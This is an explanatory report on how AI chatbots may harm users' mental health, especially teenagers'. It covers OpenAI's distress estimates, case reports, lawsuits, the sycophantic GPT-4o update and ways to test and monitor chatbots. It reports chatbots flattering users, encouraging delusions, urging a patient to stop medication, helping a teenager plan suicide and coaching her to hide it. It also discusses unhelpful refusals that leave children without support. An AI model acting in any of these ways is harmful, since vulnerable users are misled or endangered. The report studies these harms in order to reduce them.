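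The World Health Organization estimates that about 0.3% of people worldwide have schizophrenia and 0.5% have bipolar disorder. At those rates, about 6.4 million weekly ChatGPT users would have one of these illnesses. If one in 11 of them showed symptoms of psychosis or mania while chatting, they alone would account for the 560,000.

OpenAI's figures measure distress among ChatGPT's users, so they can't establish whether ChatGPT caused any of it. If ChatGPT caused a tenth of the suicidal planning, that would be 120,000 people a week, but it would have raised the share of users only from 0.135% to 0.15%. Nobody could detect a difference that small by comparing the figures with national surveys.

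OpenAI acknowledged that its estimates are also sensitive to error. If its software wrongly flagged one healthy user in 2,000 as psychotic or manic, that would be about 400,000 people a week. Role-play makes such mistakes more likely. Blake and colleagues report that software Anthropic used to classify conversations often mislabeled games of Dungeons & Dragons as harmful.

OpenAI could learn much more by comparing groups of users randomly given different versions of ChatGPT. If signs of mania were more common among users of a more sycophantic version, the model would probably be the reason. Errors in the software would also matter less if they were about as common in both groups.

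### Reports of delusions and other harm

The psychiatrist Allen Frances and a student, Ms. Ramos, searched academic databases and the press for reports of chatbot harm from November 2024 to July 2025. Their *Preliminary Report on Chatbot Iatrogenic Dangers* (Psychiatric Times, 2025) includes reports involving suicide, self-harm, delusions, eating disorders and sexual approaches to children. ("Iatrogenic" means caused by treatment.)

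Several cases concerned delusions. A chatbot convinced one man with no history of mental illness that he was living in a simulated reality, and he followed its advice to have little contact with friends and family. ChatGPT persuaded a woman with severe mental illness that her diagnosis was wrong and that she should stop taking her medication. Sycophancy could explain both cases. ChatGPT agreed with a user who believed they were the "chosen one", a claim a friend would probably have disputed.

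People with psychosis often build delusions around the technology of their time, and before chatbots this was often radio or television. A delusion about ChatGPT therefore does not by itself show that ChatGPT caused the illness. Frances and Ramos describe most cases in a sentence or two, which is too little to check whether the symptoms faded when the person stopped using the chatbot.

They call their evidence "necessarily anecdotal", and it has other weaknesses. At least eight of their references are to one technology news site, Futurism, and this reliance on news coverage recalls the newspaper stories behind "Facebook depression". Their list of chatbots includes BetterHelp and Amwell, which mainly connect patients with human professionals. They also mix real cases with tests in which someone posed as a patient, and describe at least one real case as a test. They say somebody tested Replika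 by claiming he wanted to kill the Queen, but the BBC story they cite is about a real man, Jaswant Singh Chail, who broke into the grounds of Windsor Castle with a crossbow in December 2021 after his Replika companion had encouraged him.

Even so, these reports are a stronger warning than the pediatricians had in 2011. Many of them rest on what a chatbot wrote, which others can read and check. Several of the failures come from a deliberate test in which a psychiatrist posed as a desperate 14-year-old boy with ten chatbots, and several urged him to kill himself. The test doesn't show how often a real boy would get such a reply, but one such reply is enough for a company to know that something is wrong.

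### What teenagers say about relying on chatbots

Teenagers have themselves described becoming emotionally dependent on chatbots. *Understanding Teen Overreliance on AI Companion Chatbots Through Self-Reported Reddit Narratives* (Namvarpour, Brofsky and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 318 posts from a Reddit forum about Character.AI, all by users who gave their age as 13 to 17. Many had started using Character.AI for support or to make up stories, and then became strongly attached. They described losing sleep, doing worse at school and drifting away from friends. Some tried to stop, missed the characters and went back.

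The researchers compared these accounts with six features that psychologists use to define behavioral addiction, including withdrawal, relapse and needing more and more of the activity. The posts fit, but the researchers had found them by searching for words such as "addict", "obsess" and "unhealthy", so a good fit was likely. The forum had more than 2.5 million members, and the study can't show how many teenagers have this problem. It is more useful for showing how some of them stopped, often after noticing the harm, getting more involved in life offline or becoming annoyed by new restrictions in the app.

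*What Parents Can See* (Berkane, Bischops and colleagues, 2026) compared 1,489 posts about AI companions from forums for teenagers with 139 from forums for parents. These were general forums, where casual users and skeptics also post. An AI model sorted most of the posts.

| Subject of the post | Teenagers' forums | Parents' forums |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional support as a benefit | 27% | 5% |
| Attachment or dependence as a risk | 19% | 16% |
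| Sexual or age-inappropriate content as a risk | 6% | 47% |

Teenagers thus mentioned emotional support as a benefit more often than dependence as a risk. Berkane and colleagues think parents miss emotional use because a girl who complains to a chatbot about a friend gives them nothing to notice, while sexual messages stand out as soon as they read the chat. The parents' percentages are imprecise, since 5% of 139 posts is only seven. But if the pattern holds, a reporting system that relied on parents would receive many complaints about sexual content and few reports about teenagers who depend on a chatbot for comfort or benefit from it.

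Benefits are also less likely than harms to reach the news or the courts. Some Replika users in the student survey said the chatbot had stopped them from thinking about suicide, and even Frances and Ramos say that chatbots can be "excellent supportive therapists" for everyday stress and mild problems. Doubts about cause are as good a reason to discount these benefits as to discount the harms.

### Lawsuits against chatbot companies

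No court had found a chatbot company liable for a death or injury by October 25, 2026, according to *ai chatbot lawsuits* (Moen, 2026), a review of court records on an app maker's website. The largest group of cases was still before a San Francisco judge in December. The claims below about the companies' conduct are therefore mostly allegations.

Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, the maker of Character.AI, in October 2024, alleging that the app had caused the death of her 14-year-old son. She also sued Google, Google's parent company and the two founders of Character Technologies. The defendants argued that the First Amendment's protection of free speech barred all her claims. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the case go ahead, writing that she was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the chatbot's output was speech. She also ruled that the app counted as a product for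 claims arising from defects in the app, such as the alleged lack of age checks, rather than from ideas its characters expressed.

That ruling helped later plaintiffs, because a company can be liable for a defective product even if it was not careless. But it didn't decide whether Garcia's allegations were true, and no court will, because the parties settled. They told the court about the agreement in January 2026. Moen notes that it was part of a larger settlement with numerous families, and that its terms are not in the court record. Garcia permanently dropped the case in October. Character.AI filed for bankruptcy the same week, citing legal and operational troubles, according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*.

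The parents of Adam Raine, who died by suicide at 16, sued OpenAI in August 2025. They allege that ChatGPT advised him on methods and discouraged him from confiding in his family, and that OpenAI's software flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm. OpenAI denies responsibility and says that Adam misused ChatGPT and that it urged him to seek help more than 100 times. Both counts could be accurate, in which case OpenAI's systems repeatedly detected the danger but the conversations continued.

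By December 2026, the San Francisco judge was overseeing 33 coordinated lawsuits against OpenAI, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). In one, a Lebanese father alleges that ChatGPT acted as a philosophy mentor to his 15-year-old son and romanticized death. A central dispute is whether ChatGPT is a product, as the families say, or a service, as OpenAI says, because the stricter rules for defective products would not apply to a service.

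State governments have also sued OpenAI. Florida sued in June 2026, and the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate but coordinated suits on October 14. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the states mainly accuse the company of claiming its products were safe when they were harmful. They also allege that it used sycophancy and imitation of human emotion to make users dependent, and collected children's data without proper consent. Like the New Mexico verdict against Meta, a verdict on deception would show little about how many people ChatGPT has harmed.

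In November 2026 the parents of a 13-year-old girl in North Carolina, called Emma in the complaint, sued Google. The New Indian Express' *Google sued over suicide-related AI chats on school computer* (2026) reports that her school had blocked ChatGPT and Google's Gemini app on her laptop but not Google's search engine, which includes a chatbot called AI Mode. Her lawyers allege in EdTech Law Center's *Emma v. Google* (2026) that within about three months she was exchanging thousands of messages a month with AI Mode. They say the chatbot told her she had several severe psychological disorders, helped her plan her suicide and coached her to hide her distress. The school's monitoring software flagged one of her documents in March, and her parents intervened. Google says it is reviewing the claims and that AI Mode has safeguards against self-harm.

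Emma was not looking for a companion. If the allegations are right, a teenager can come to depend on a chatbot inside a search engine, and a survey limited to companion apps would not record her use of it.

The number of lawsuits is not evidence that chatbots cause suicides. About 9 people in every 100,000 worldwide die by suicide each year. At that rate, some 72,000 of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users would die by suicide in a year even if the chatbot had no effect on anyone. The conversations matter much more than the number of lawsuits, because they show what the chatbot wrote to someone in danger, but so far the public has mostly seen extracts that lawyers chose.

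### Which warnings came sooner than for social media

| Warning | Social media | Chatbots |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors published a warning | Facebook, 7 years after launch | ChatGPT, under 3 years |
| The public saw company figures on users' distress | Instagram, 11 years, through a leak | ChatGPT, about 3 years, from OpenAI |
| A public case linked a teenager's death to what the product had shown him or her | Instagram, 12 years, at an inquest | Character.AI, under 3 years, in a lawsuit |
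| States sued over harm to young users | Instagram, 13 years | ChatGPT, under 4 years |

This is partly because a conversation with a chatbot leaves a written record, which parents can often find on the child's phone or computer. Doctors, reporters and lawyers had also learned from social media what to look for. Bernard and Hendrix suggest that the Meta settlement may have encouraged the states to sue OpenAI.

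The comparison makes chatbots look somewhat better than it should, because it counts from the release of ChatGPT and Character.AI and leaves out Replika, which is older. Chail's messages to his Replika companion were an early warning about the app, but the public did not learn of them until his court case in 2023.

Chatbots also spread much faster than social media did. Facebook had about 500 million users six years after its launch, a few months before the pediatricians' warning. ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users when OpenAI published its estimates, less than three years after its launch. The warnings about ChatGPT came sooner after its launch, but at least as many people were already using it.

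## Tests before release: what they would have caught, and what they can catch in chatbots

Lawsuits and case reports reveal a harm only after someone has suffered it. Companies can find some problems sooner by testing a product before releasing it to everyone. OpenAI tested its GPT-4o update of April 2025, but withdrew it within days because it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI had based its decision to launch on tests that measured whether users liked the new version, not how it affected them.

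### How a sycophantic model passed its tests

OpenAI trains ChatGPT partly by scoring its answers, to make high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the April update added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. The company thinks this score, along with other changes, weakened the influence of the main score, which had limited sycophancy.

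OpenAI checked the update in four ways. It ran automated tests on fixed sets of prompts, and safety tests on subjects such as suicide. Experienced staff chatted with the model to see how it felt to use, which they called a "vibe check". The company also ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small group of users and comparing their ratings and usage with those of users who still had the old one.

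The automated results looked good, and users in the A/B test liked the update. They were also more likely to come back every day, according to *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a *New York Times* investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. Some staff testers thought the model felt slightly off. OpenAI says its hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy, but three employees told the reporters that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. On either account, OpenAI had a warning from its own experts and gave more weight to the A/B test.

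The rollout finished on Friday, April 25, and users complained immediately. One mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it had potential. OpenAI changed the model's instructions on Sunday night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. But that version, from late March, was also too sycophantic, according to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Users had noticed the sudden change but were less likely to notice the milder flattery they already had.

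OpenAI admitted that its launch process had no test for sycophancy, although sycophancy was against its own guidelines for the model. Its competitor Anthropic had developed such a test in 2022. OpenAI said it would add one, give more weight to hands-on testers, let some volunteers try updates early, and treat personality problems as a reason to block a launch even when the A/B test results looked good.

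In an earlier explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. But people can be satisfied for a long time with something that is bad for them. When OpenAI retired GPT-4o in February 2026, some users protested that its successor was cold, according to Fortune (2026). Their loyalty doesn't show whether GPT-4o had helped them or made them dependent.

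Testing a social media feature on engagement alone has the same fault. Suppose a new notification brings a 14-year-old back to an app at 1am for 20 minutes. The company would count her visit as a success and would not record that she was tired at school. In both cases the random comparison is sound, and the company only needs to ask both groups about something other than the product.

### Forecasting and technology assessment

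Technology assessment is an organized attempt to work out a technology's side effects before it spreads. The US Congress had an office for this from 1972 to 1995. In an assessment, a team describes the product and its likely users, asks experts and users what might go well or badly, judges how likely and serious each effect is, and suggests what to do.

In structured forecasting, forecasters separately give a probability for a precise question, such as whether more than a fifth of 15-year-olds will say in 2013 that they check Facebook after midnight. They then compare reasons and revise their answers. Once the result is known, an organizer can score each forecast by squaring the gap between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better.

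A panel of experts in 2009 could have predicted cyberbullying and lost sleep, since psychologists already had good reasons to expect both. It might well have been wrong about mood, because the best surveys of the time pointed to benefits. Paying twenty experts $1,000 a day each for a five-day week would have cost $100,000.

Researchers foresaw some of the harms of chatbots. In 2020 Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research at OpenAI, tested the company's technology, which Replika was then using, by asking it about eating disorders and suicidal thoughts, and it sometimes gave disturbing, detailed guidance. She later told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that some harm to users "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen". In 2021 a researcher described the risk of "sycophant models", but four years later OpenAI still had no launch test for sycophancy. A forecast does little to prevent harm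 unless someone turns it into a test and decides which result would stop the launch.

Some published warnings also come late. *Emerging tech, emerging mental health risks*, from the think tank Centre for Future Generations, argues that governments shouldn't wait for proof that a technology causes harm. But its chatbot examples include delusions, deaths and the GPT-4o update, all of which had already happened. It comes closer to a forecast when it warns that companies could use brain activity sensed by headphones and glasses to target people with content when they are emotionally vulnerable.

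### Children's impact assessments

An impact assessment sets out how one product could affect children of different ages and what the company will do about each risk. Laws increasingly call for something like this. Britain's Online Safety Act of 2023 defines harm as physical or psychological, and Carozza and Nossel (2025) note in *What AI Companies Can Learn From Social Media’s Tribulations* that European rules already require companies to foresee, disclose and act on risks. Both writers sit on the Oversight Board that Meta created, so they know these duties from their work on social media.

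*Risk of What?* (Fearnley, Cairns and colleagues, 2025) suggests borrowing bow-tie analysis from safety engineering. Assessors write an unwanted event in the middle of a page, its causes on the left and its consequences on the right. They put preventive measures between the causes and the event, and damage-limiting measures between the event and its consequences.

For Snapchat, the event might be an adult stranger messaging a 13-year-old. One cause would be a setting that lets strangers contact her, and blocking such messages by default would be a preventive measure. One consequence would be sextortion, and a report button that reaches a person quickly would limit the damage. Snapchat's makers could have drawn this diagram when the app launched in 2011, more than a decade before Snap's employees were discussing the volume of sextortion reports.

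The method is much weaker for depression. Assessors could have written down "girls compare themselves with their classmates" in 2010, but the diagram would not have shown whether this affected one girl in ten or one in a thousand. Fearnley and colleagues would call a product unsafe only if the risk was unacceptable, but they define psychological harm broadly enough to include frustration, and a long list of minor harms could distract from the serious ones.

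A bow-tie diagram would have exposed the gap in OpenAI's process. If the event was "the chatbot encourages a user's delusion", training on thumbs-up ratings would be an obvious cause, and the diagram would have shown that no sycophancy test stood between the two. Three employees could produce such an assessment in about a month. But executives could file it without acting on it, much as Meta's leaders allowed face-altering filters after a 2019 email warned against them.

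### Staged release with a holdout group

In a staged release, a company gives a feature to perhaps 1% of users, then 10%, and then nearly everyone, checking for problems at each stage. It can also keep a holdout group of randomly chosen users who go without the feature for months. Before starting, the company decides what to measure and what result would make it stop. It asks both groups about sleep, mood and time with friends, then again after one, three and six months. It compares everyone by the group they were assigned to, including people who got the feature but hardly used it, because leaving them out would undo the random assignment.

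Facebook could have used a holdout group to find out by 2010 whether late-night notifications reduced teenagers' sleep. A sample of 12,800 people is enough to detect an effect of 0.05 standard deviations, and paying them $5 per survey for four short surveys would cost $256,000. The company might lose more than that in advertising revenue if the results persuaded it to drop a popular feature.

Like a deactivation study, a holdout group can miss harm that passes between users, so to test the like button properly, Facebook would have had to give it to some whole schools and withhold it from others. Surveys of a few thousand people would also miss most sextortion. The outcry over Facebook's 2012 experiment on emotional posts is a good reason to ask for consent, including parents' consent for teenagers.

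To measure rare crises, a chatbot company can count warning signs in conversations instead of relying on surveys. OpenAI estimates that 0.07% of weekly ChatGPT users show possible signs of psychosis or mania. To detect a version that raised this share by half, OpenAI would need about 110,000 users in each of the two groups it compared. Detecting a rise of a tenth would take about 2.4 million per group, and the two groups together would still be only 0.6% of ChatGPT's weekly users.

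Frequent updates are a harder problem. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in its first year, so a six-month study would produce results for a version that most people no longer used. The company could instead test a trait that lasts across updates, such as how friendly the chatbot is or whether it remembers past conversations, by randomly assigning each user a setting and keeping it fixed when the model changes.

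### Scripted tests and the people who judge them

Testers can also pose as users. On social media, a tester can register as a 13-year-old, follow a few accounts about dieting or sadness, and record what the app recommends. This would have taken a few days. Testers could have found self-harm posts this way on Tumblr by 2012 and on Instagram before Molly Russell died in 2017. They could not have detected depression, because the test doesn't measure how real users feel.

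This method suits chatbots better because the company's own product writes the replies. The Center for Countering Digital Hate's *Fake Friend* (2025) tested ChatGPT with 20 prompts for each of three invented 13-year-olds, concerned with self-harm, eating disorders and drugs. Sessions lasted up to two hours. According to Altiorem's *Fake friend*, 66% of replies to the eating disorder prompts were harmful, the highest share of the three, and 47% of all harmful replies offered a personalized follow-up. The researchers chose prompts to expose failures, so a typical teenager would see far fewer harmful replies.

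To write realistic scripts, testers need to know what goes wrong. *Understanding Generative AI Risks for Youth* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) identifies 84 risks, including emotional dependence and withdrawal from real relationships, in 344 chat logs, 30,305 Reddit posts and comments, and 153 reported incidents. One kind of risk, in which a chatbot exploits a young person's immaturity, appeared only in the chat logs. Those logs came from 11 people, some of them young adults, so other risks may be missing, and the list can't show which risks are common.

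Cha, Shukla and colleagues drew on this list to write 12 scenarios for *Beyond "I Can't Help with That"* (2026). They showed some of them, each with two real chatbot replies, to 19 American social workers, therapists and others who work with vulnerable children. In one scenario, a 14-year-old asked for gift ideas for a 33-year-old partner, and a chatbot supplied some without mentioning the age gap. The practitioners also disliked long answers, which they thought younger children wouldn't read. One warned that a girl who doesn't realize she is being abused would never call a hotline with "sexual assault" in its name.

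The practitioners' most important criticism was that a lonely child who finally asks for help and gets a refusal might conclude that nobody will ever help. Many child-safety benchmarks, which are standard sets of test prompts with scores, count a refusal as a safe answer. The practitioners mostly wanted chatbots to ask questions and then direct the child to a trusted adult, but they didn't always agree on who that was. For the same scenario, one practitioner endorsed advice to talk to the child's mother and another thought that advice could be very dangerous. A single score for "safe" replies hides such disagreements. The researchers deliberately picked contrasting replies, so their study doesn't show how often chatbots get this wrong.

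### What OpenAI reports about self-harm, reliance and minors

OpenAI began publishing scores for emotional reliance after the GPT-4o episode. In OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*, the share of acceptable replies in difficult conversations rose from 51% for the August 2025 version of GPT-5 to 98% for the October version on emotional reliance, and from 27% to 93% on mental health. Human experts saw a smaller improvement. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations*, they found 39% fewer undesired replies from the new GPT-5 than from GPT-4o. The two comparisons used different older models, but the experts' result is a reason not to take the 93% score as evidence that the problem is nearly solved.

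In August 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) reported the first scores specifically for under-18s. They show how often replies to difficult prompts met OpenAI's standards for teenagers.

| Subject of the test | GPT-5.5 Instant, June | GPT-5.6 Sol, August |
|---|---|---|
| Eating disorders | 63.5% | 80.8% |
| Age-restricted goods and dangerous challenges | 72.5% | 86.5% |
| Gore | 83.2% | 87.2% |
| Emotional reliance | 93.7% | 92.1% |
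| Sexual content | 96.2% | 97.1% |
| Self-harm | 97.7% | 98.7% |

OpenAI reports that none of the differences was statistically significant. If that includes the 17-point gain on eating disorders, the test probably contained fewer than about 50 independent conversations per model, which is few for a product that millions of teenagers use. The next month, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reported improvements over GPT-5.6 Sol in all six categories. It also reported fewer refusals of harmless requests, which partly addresses the practitioners' complaint.

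OpenAI also tests longer exchanges by having software play a troubled user who reacts to each reply. In August 2026 the share of acceptable replies about self-harm in these conversations fell from 96.7% to 90.1%, a statistically significant drop. At the lower rate, a conversation with 20 replies would have an 88% chance of at least one unacceptable reply (1 − 0.901²⁰), compared with 49% before. The true chances are probably lower, because unacceptable replies tend to cluster in the same conversations and OpenAI designed these conversations to be unusually hard.

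OpenAI released the model anyway because its live test with real users had shown no increase in undesirable replies. This was a better reason than it had in April 2025, when its live test measured what people liked. But a live test can easily miss a problem that arises only in rare conversations, which the simulated users were meant to reproduce.

Improving one kind of reply doesn't necessarily improve another. When OpenAI tested a new voice model, the model's score on self-harm rose from 89% to 96%, but its score on emotional reliance fell from 88% to 82%. Cha and colleagues mention protections that don't depend on replies, including parental monitoring at OpenAI and a minimum age at Anthropic, though they point out that the parent who gets the alerts may be the person harming the child.

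### Harm that builds up over months

Scripted tests finish within hours and measure the chatbot's replies, not their effect on people. In the British trial of friendlier and colder chatbots, people's preference for the friendly ones shrank over 20 conversations while their attachment grew. A test that ended after the first conversation would have missed both changes. The harm from flattery may also build up over time. One reply that praises a bad business idea does little damage, but a man who hears the same praise every day for three months might quit his job.

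Longer scripts solve only part of this problem. OpenAI starts some of its tests partway through very long conversations that include bad replies from older models, to see whether the new model goes along with them. This is useful because the company has admitted that its safeguards can weaken in long conversations. Psychiatrists at Stanford who compared GPT-5 with GPT-4o in October 2025 found that GPT-5 was better at recognizing mental health problems but still couldn't detect harmful patterns over many exchanges.

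A company could simulate three months of daily chats, but its programmers would first have to decide how a lonely 14-year-old responds to constant reassurance. She might feel confident enough to talk to her classmates, or she might stop trying to. The simulation would only repeat what the programmers had assumed. To find out which happens, the company would have to follow real teenagers for three months, with their parents' consent, and compare them with a holdout group.

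## Monitoring after release: registries, outside access and duties to disclose

Some harms appear only after millions of people have used a chatbot for months, even if its maker tested it carefully. With social media, no public office collected reports of harm, outside researchers could rarely see the companies' data, and the companies could keep their own findings secret. Researchers and lawmakers have proposed remedies for all three problems, and a few are now law.

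### Registries and "minimum viable evidence"

Orben and Matias (2025) argue in *Fixing the science of digital technology harms* that science has fallen too far behind new technology to assess its effects. According to the University of Cambridge, they want to break a cycle in which companies leave safety research to university scientists, who lack money and data and so produce little causal evidence in time. Governments then struggle to justify regulation, which gives companies even less reason to pay for the research.

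One proposal is a public registry where anyone could report a harm, as people do with car crashes or polluted rivers. Officials could also add questions about technology to existing records, such as death records. This would help in Britain, where most suicide records contain nothing about the person's internet use.

Consumer Reports suggests turning such reports into a "Bad if True" list. A possible harm would go on the list after a severe incident, before anyone had confirmed the harm, and new evidence would move it up, down or off the list. Researchers could cite the list when applying for grants, and companies could start work on a fix before a law required one.

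Orben and Matias would also test remedies while research on causes continues. Suppose teenagers report that a companion app sends messages urging them to stay whenever they say goodbye. The company could turn these messages off for a random half of users and ask everyone about dependence a few months later, instead of waiting while researchers spend three years trying to show that the messages make users dependent. If the users without the messages were less dependent, the company would have both a remedy and good evidence about the cause.

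"Minimum viable evidence" is the amount of evidence needed to start such tests. Panels of experts, affected people or members of the public would set it, and it would be lower for a company that obstructed outside research and hid its own safety testing, which gives companies a reason to cooperate. Refusing access to researchers can also be evidence that a product is harmful. Suppose companies with a harmful product refuse access 80% of the time, and companies with a safe one refuse 40% of the time because of privacy or trade secrets. A refusal would then double the odds of harm, raising a probability of 12% (the earlier estimate for social media in 2012) to 21%. But a regulator who both raised the probability and lowered the threshold would partly count the same refusal twice.

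### False alarms and publicity

Lloyd-Hurwitz and Przybylski warn that policies based on overstated evidence can do unintended harm. Mansfield and colleagues, including Przybylski, give examples from gaming. South Korea barred under-16s from online games between midnight and 6am from 2011 to 2021, but research suggested the law had no effect. China limits under-18s to three hours of games a week, but one study suggests this has not reduced heavy play.

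These are good arguments against national restrictions based on weak evidence. They are less persuasive against minimum viable evidence, which would only lead to a trial. A trial of South Korea's curfew might have shown that it didn't work before the whole country adopted it. The greater danger is that journalists or politicians would treat an entry on the list as a finding, as newspapers did with "Facebook depression". Each entry should therefore state what is still unproven.

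Publicity could also distort the reports. Suppose a registry gets 20 reports a week about a chatbot, and then 100 in the week after a television documentary. Staff could check when each incident happened. If most of the extra 80 reports are about incidents from before the documentary, the publicity probably prompted them, and the harm may not be growing. Staff could also ask for the conversation to confirm what the chatbot wrote, even if publicity had prompted the report.

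A registry that collects only reports of harm would miss people whom a chatbot had helped. Collecting reports of good experiences too would take little extra work, and officials could use them to see what a restriction might take away.

### What researchers should measure now

Mansfield and colleagues think research on AI could easily repeat the mistakes of research on social media. Studies that asked teenagers how often they use AI would worry them even more than studies of total screen time do, because AI will be part of so many other products. A girl who asks a chatbot about algebra and one who tells it she wants to die might both report half an hour a day. They advise starting with interviews to find out how children use AI, then collecting records of use instead of relying on memory. They also want researchers to measure other things that affect mental health, such as poverty and family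 circumstances, and to include children outside rich countries.

Two reviews found that effects became smaller or more consistent as study quality improved. Poor early studies of chatbots could therefore exaggerate the harm, but they could also miss it by averaging very different uses together.

This advice and the failures of earlier surveys suggest what a cohort study, which follows the same children for years, should start collecting now.

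| What to measure | How | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Time on each chatbot, including at night | Phone records or copies of users' data | Teenagers estimate their own use badly |
| Purpose, such as homework, role-play or comfort | Short questions, and conversations they agree to share | Different uses may have opposite effects |
| Version, voice, memory and character | Copies of users' data | Products change between surveys |
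| Distress when the chatbot is unavailable, and failed attempts to cut down | Questionnaire | These are signs of emotional dependence |
| Mood, loneliness, sleep and time with friends | Every week for a month, repeated each year | Yearly surveys can miss harm that lasts days or weeks |
| Breakups, deaths, bullying and family trouble, with dates | Questionnaire | These can cause both chatbot use and depression |
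| Whether the chatbot led them to seek help from a person | Questionnaire | Benefits matter when deciding on restrictions |

Mansfield and colleagues suggest adding questions to existing cohorts such as the ABCD Study. That would be quick, but most ABCD participants are now adults. A new cohort should record children's mood before they begin using generative AI. It should start with children of about eight, because two in five British children aged 7 to 12 were already using generative AI by 2023.

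In Pew's survey, 12% of teenagers used chatbots for emotional support. With the same share in a cohort of 10,000, researchers could compare 1,200 users with 8,800 others and detect a difference of about 0.09 standard deviations. They would need a much larger cohort to study the heaviest users separately.

### Getting data from the companies

Researchers can obtain some records without a company's help. In Britain, California, Japan and elsewhere, people have a legal right to a copy of their own data, which they can give to researchers. People who donate their conversations may have less to hide than those who refuse, and the conversations may also contain a friend's secrets. Researchers can reduce the privacy problem by having software on a teenager's own computer remove names and count topics, so that nobody else reads the text.

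The European Union's Digital Services Act goes further by requiring online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to provide data. Since October 2025, researchers studying serious risks to the public have been able to apply to a national regulator for data that isn't public. They must show that they are independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and protect the data. If the regulator approves the application, it orders the company to provide the data, though the company can ask for changes to protect security or trade secrets. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data.

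The act fits chatbots poorly because lawmakers wrote it before ChatGPT came out. It defines an online platform as a service that spreads users' material to the public, which a private conversation with a chatbot doesn't do. It more easily covers chatbots built into very large services, such as AI Mode in Google's search engine or Meta's assistant in Instagram. ChatGPT can also search the web, and OpenAI reported about 120 million monthly EU users of that feature in 2025, far above the threshold. But treating ChatGPT as a search engine might not give researchers data on conversations that didn't involve a search. Character.AI, the app that teenagers may be most attached to, is outside these rules because its 28 million active users worldwide would be too few even if they all lived in Europe.

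Character.AI's bankruptcy shows why access to users' chat records needs rules in advance. *An Update on Character.ai* (2026) announced that the company would close the app if no suitable buyer came forward. *Character.AI's bankruptcy sale and the handling of user chats* (2026) reports that the official who oversees American bankruptcies, along with 39 states and Washington, DC, asked the court to appoint someone to advise on selling users' data. The company argued that its privacy policy already allowed a transfer, and the judge encouraged the appointment but did not require it. One bidder offered $10 million for a package that included the app and users' chat histories, according to Brinsa's *Kids' Chatbot Secrets Now Have a Starting Bid*.

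Researchers could learn a great deal about dependence from the conversations, but teenagers did not write them for a buyer or a scientist. A reasonable compromise would be to let approved researchers analyze them on a secure computer, with users' consent, and take away only totals. If the app closes, researchers should ask users about their mood before and after, because thousands of people would lose their companions on the same day, whether or not they wanted to stop.

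### How companies influence research

Research can mislead when a company sets the terms of access. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) describes how a company can shape the evidence without anyone faking a result. The company can publish only flattering studies, fund scientists who already doubt that its products do harm, or choose a study design that is unlikely to detect harm.

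Meta offers examples of most of these. In one paper on benefits to well-being, its researchers counted a result as significant if chance alone would produce it less than 10% of the time. Studies of possible harm in the 2020 election used a much stricter standard. This difference makes benefits easier to find than harms, though it isn't proof of bad faith, since strict standards are good practice when researchers test dozens of outcomes.

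During the same election research, Meta made 63 temporary changes to reduce harmful content on its platforms and did not disclose them when the studies appeared. These changes may also have affected the results of the large deactivation trials of 2020. If Facebook had less harmful content than usual during the trials, they would have understated the benefit of leaving it under normal conditions.

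Meta and the Center for Open Science, a nonprofit that promotes transparent research, are running a project that will give four teams data on teenage users, but the teams cannot ask which posts the teenagers saw. Meta's own researchers found that posts close to eating-disorder content made up 10.5% of what teenagers with body-image problems saw, compared with 3.3% for other teenagers. The project can't show whether seeing such posts matters, although it may show whether hours of use do.

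Two of Mansfield's co-authors, Przybylski and Vuorre, contribute to the project. They say that the Center for Open Science invited them and that Meta had no power to approve their contributions. There is no sign that the work has changed their conclusions. Bak-Coleman and colleagues raise the more general concern that companies can choose to work with scientists who already hold convenient views, and that those scientists then get better data and more prominent careers. Their evidence comes mostly from the tobacco, drug and soda industries, and they do not show how much such selection has distorted research on social media.

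Outsiders can test ChatGPT by sending it thousands of messages, which is easier than finding out what Instagram shows a particular girl. But they can't collect other people's chatbot conversations from public pages, as they once did with posts on Twitter. Independent evidence on what chatbots write will therefore be fairly good, while evidence on how they affect users will depend heavily on the companies.

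### Why a company might prefer not to look

Meta's surveys and its unpublished deactivation study became evidence against it in court. A company that had never asked teenagers about their body image would have had no findings on it to leak. Bak-Coleman and colleagues report that four Meta employees told Congress the company's lawyers had advised researchers not to collect sensitive data, including data about children using its virtual reality headsets. The employees also said that Meta had deleted evidence of harm. Meta replied that any deletions would have been to protect children's privacy.

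A company can have a strong financial incentive not to study whether its product causes harm. Suppose it thinks a study has a 30% chance of finding harm, and that the finding would add $100 million to what it later pays in lawsuits. The study then has an expected legal cost of $30 million, more than 100 times the $256,000 cost of four short surveys of 12,800 people.

Failing to study a product's harms can also be expensive, because people it hurts can still sue, and a jury may decide that a careful company would have tested it. A company that finds a problem early can fix it while there are fewer victims. Whether a company benefits financially from looking for harms therefore depends on how courts treat one that studied a harm and acted, compared with one that never checked.

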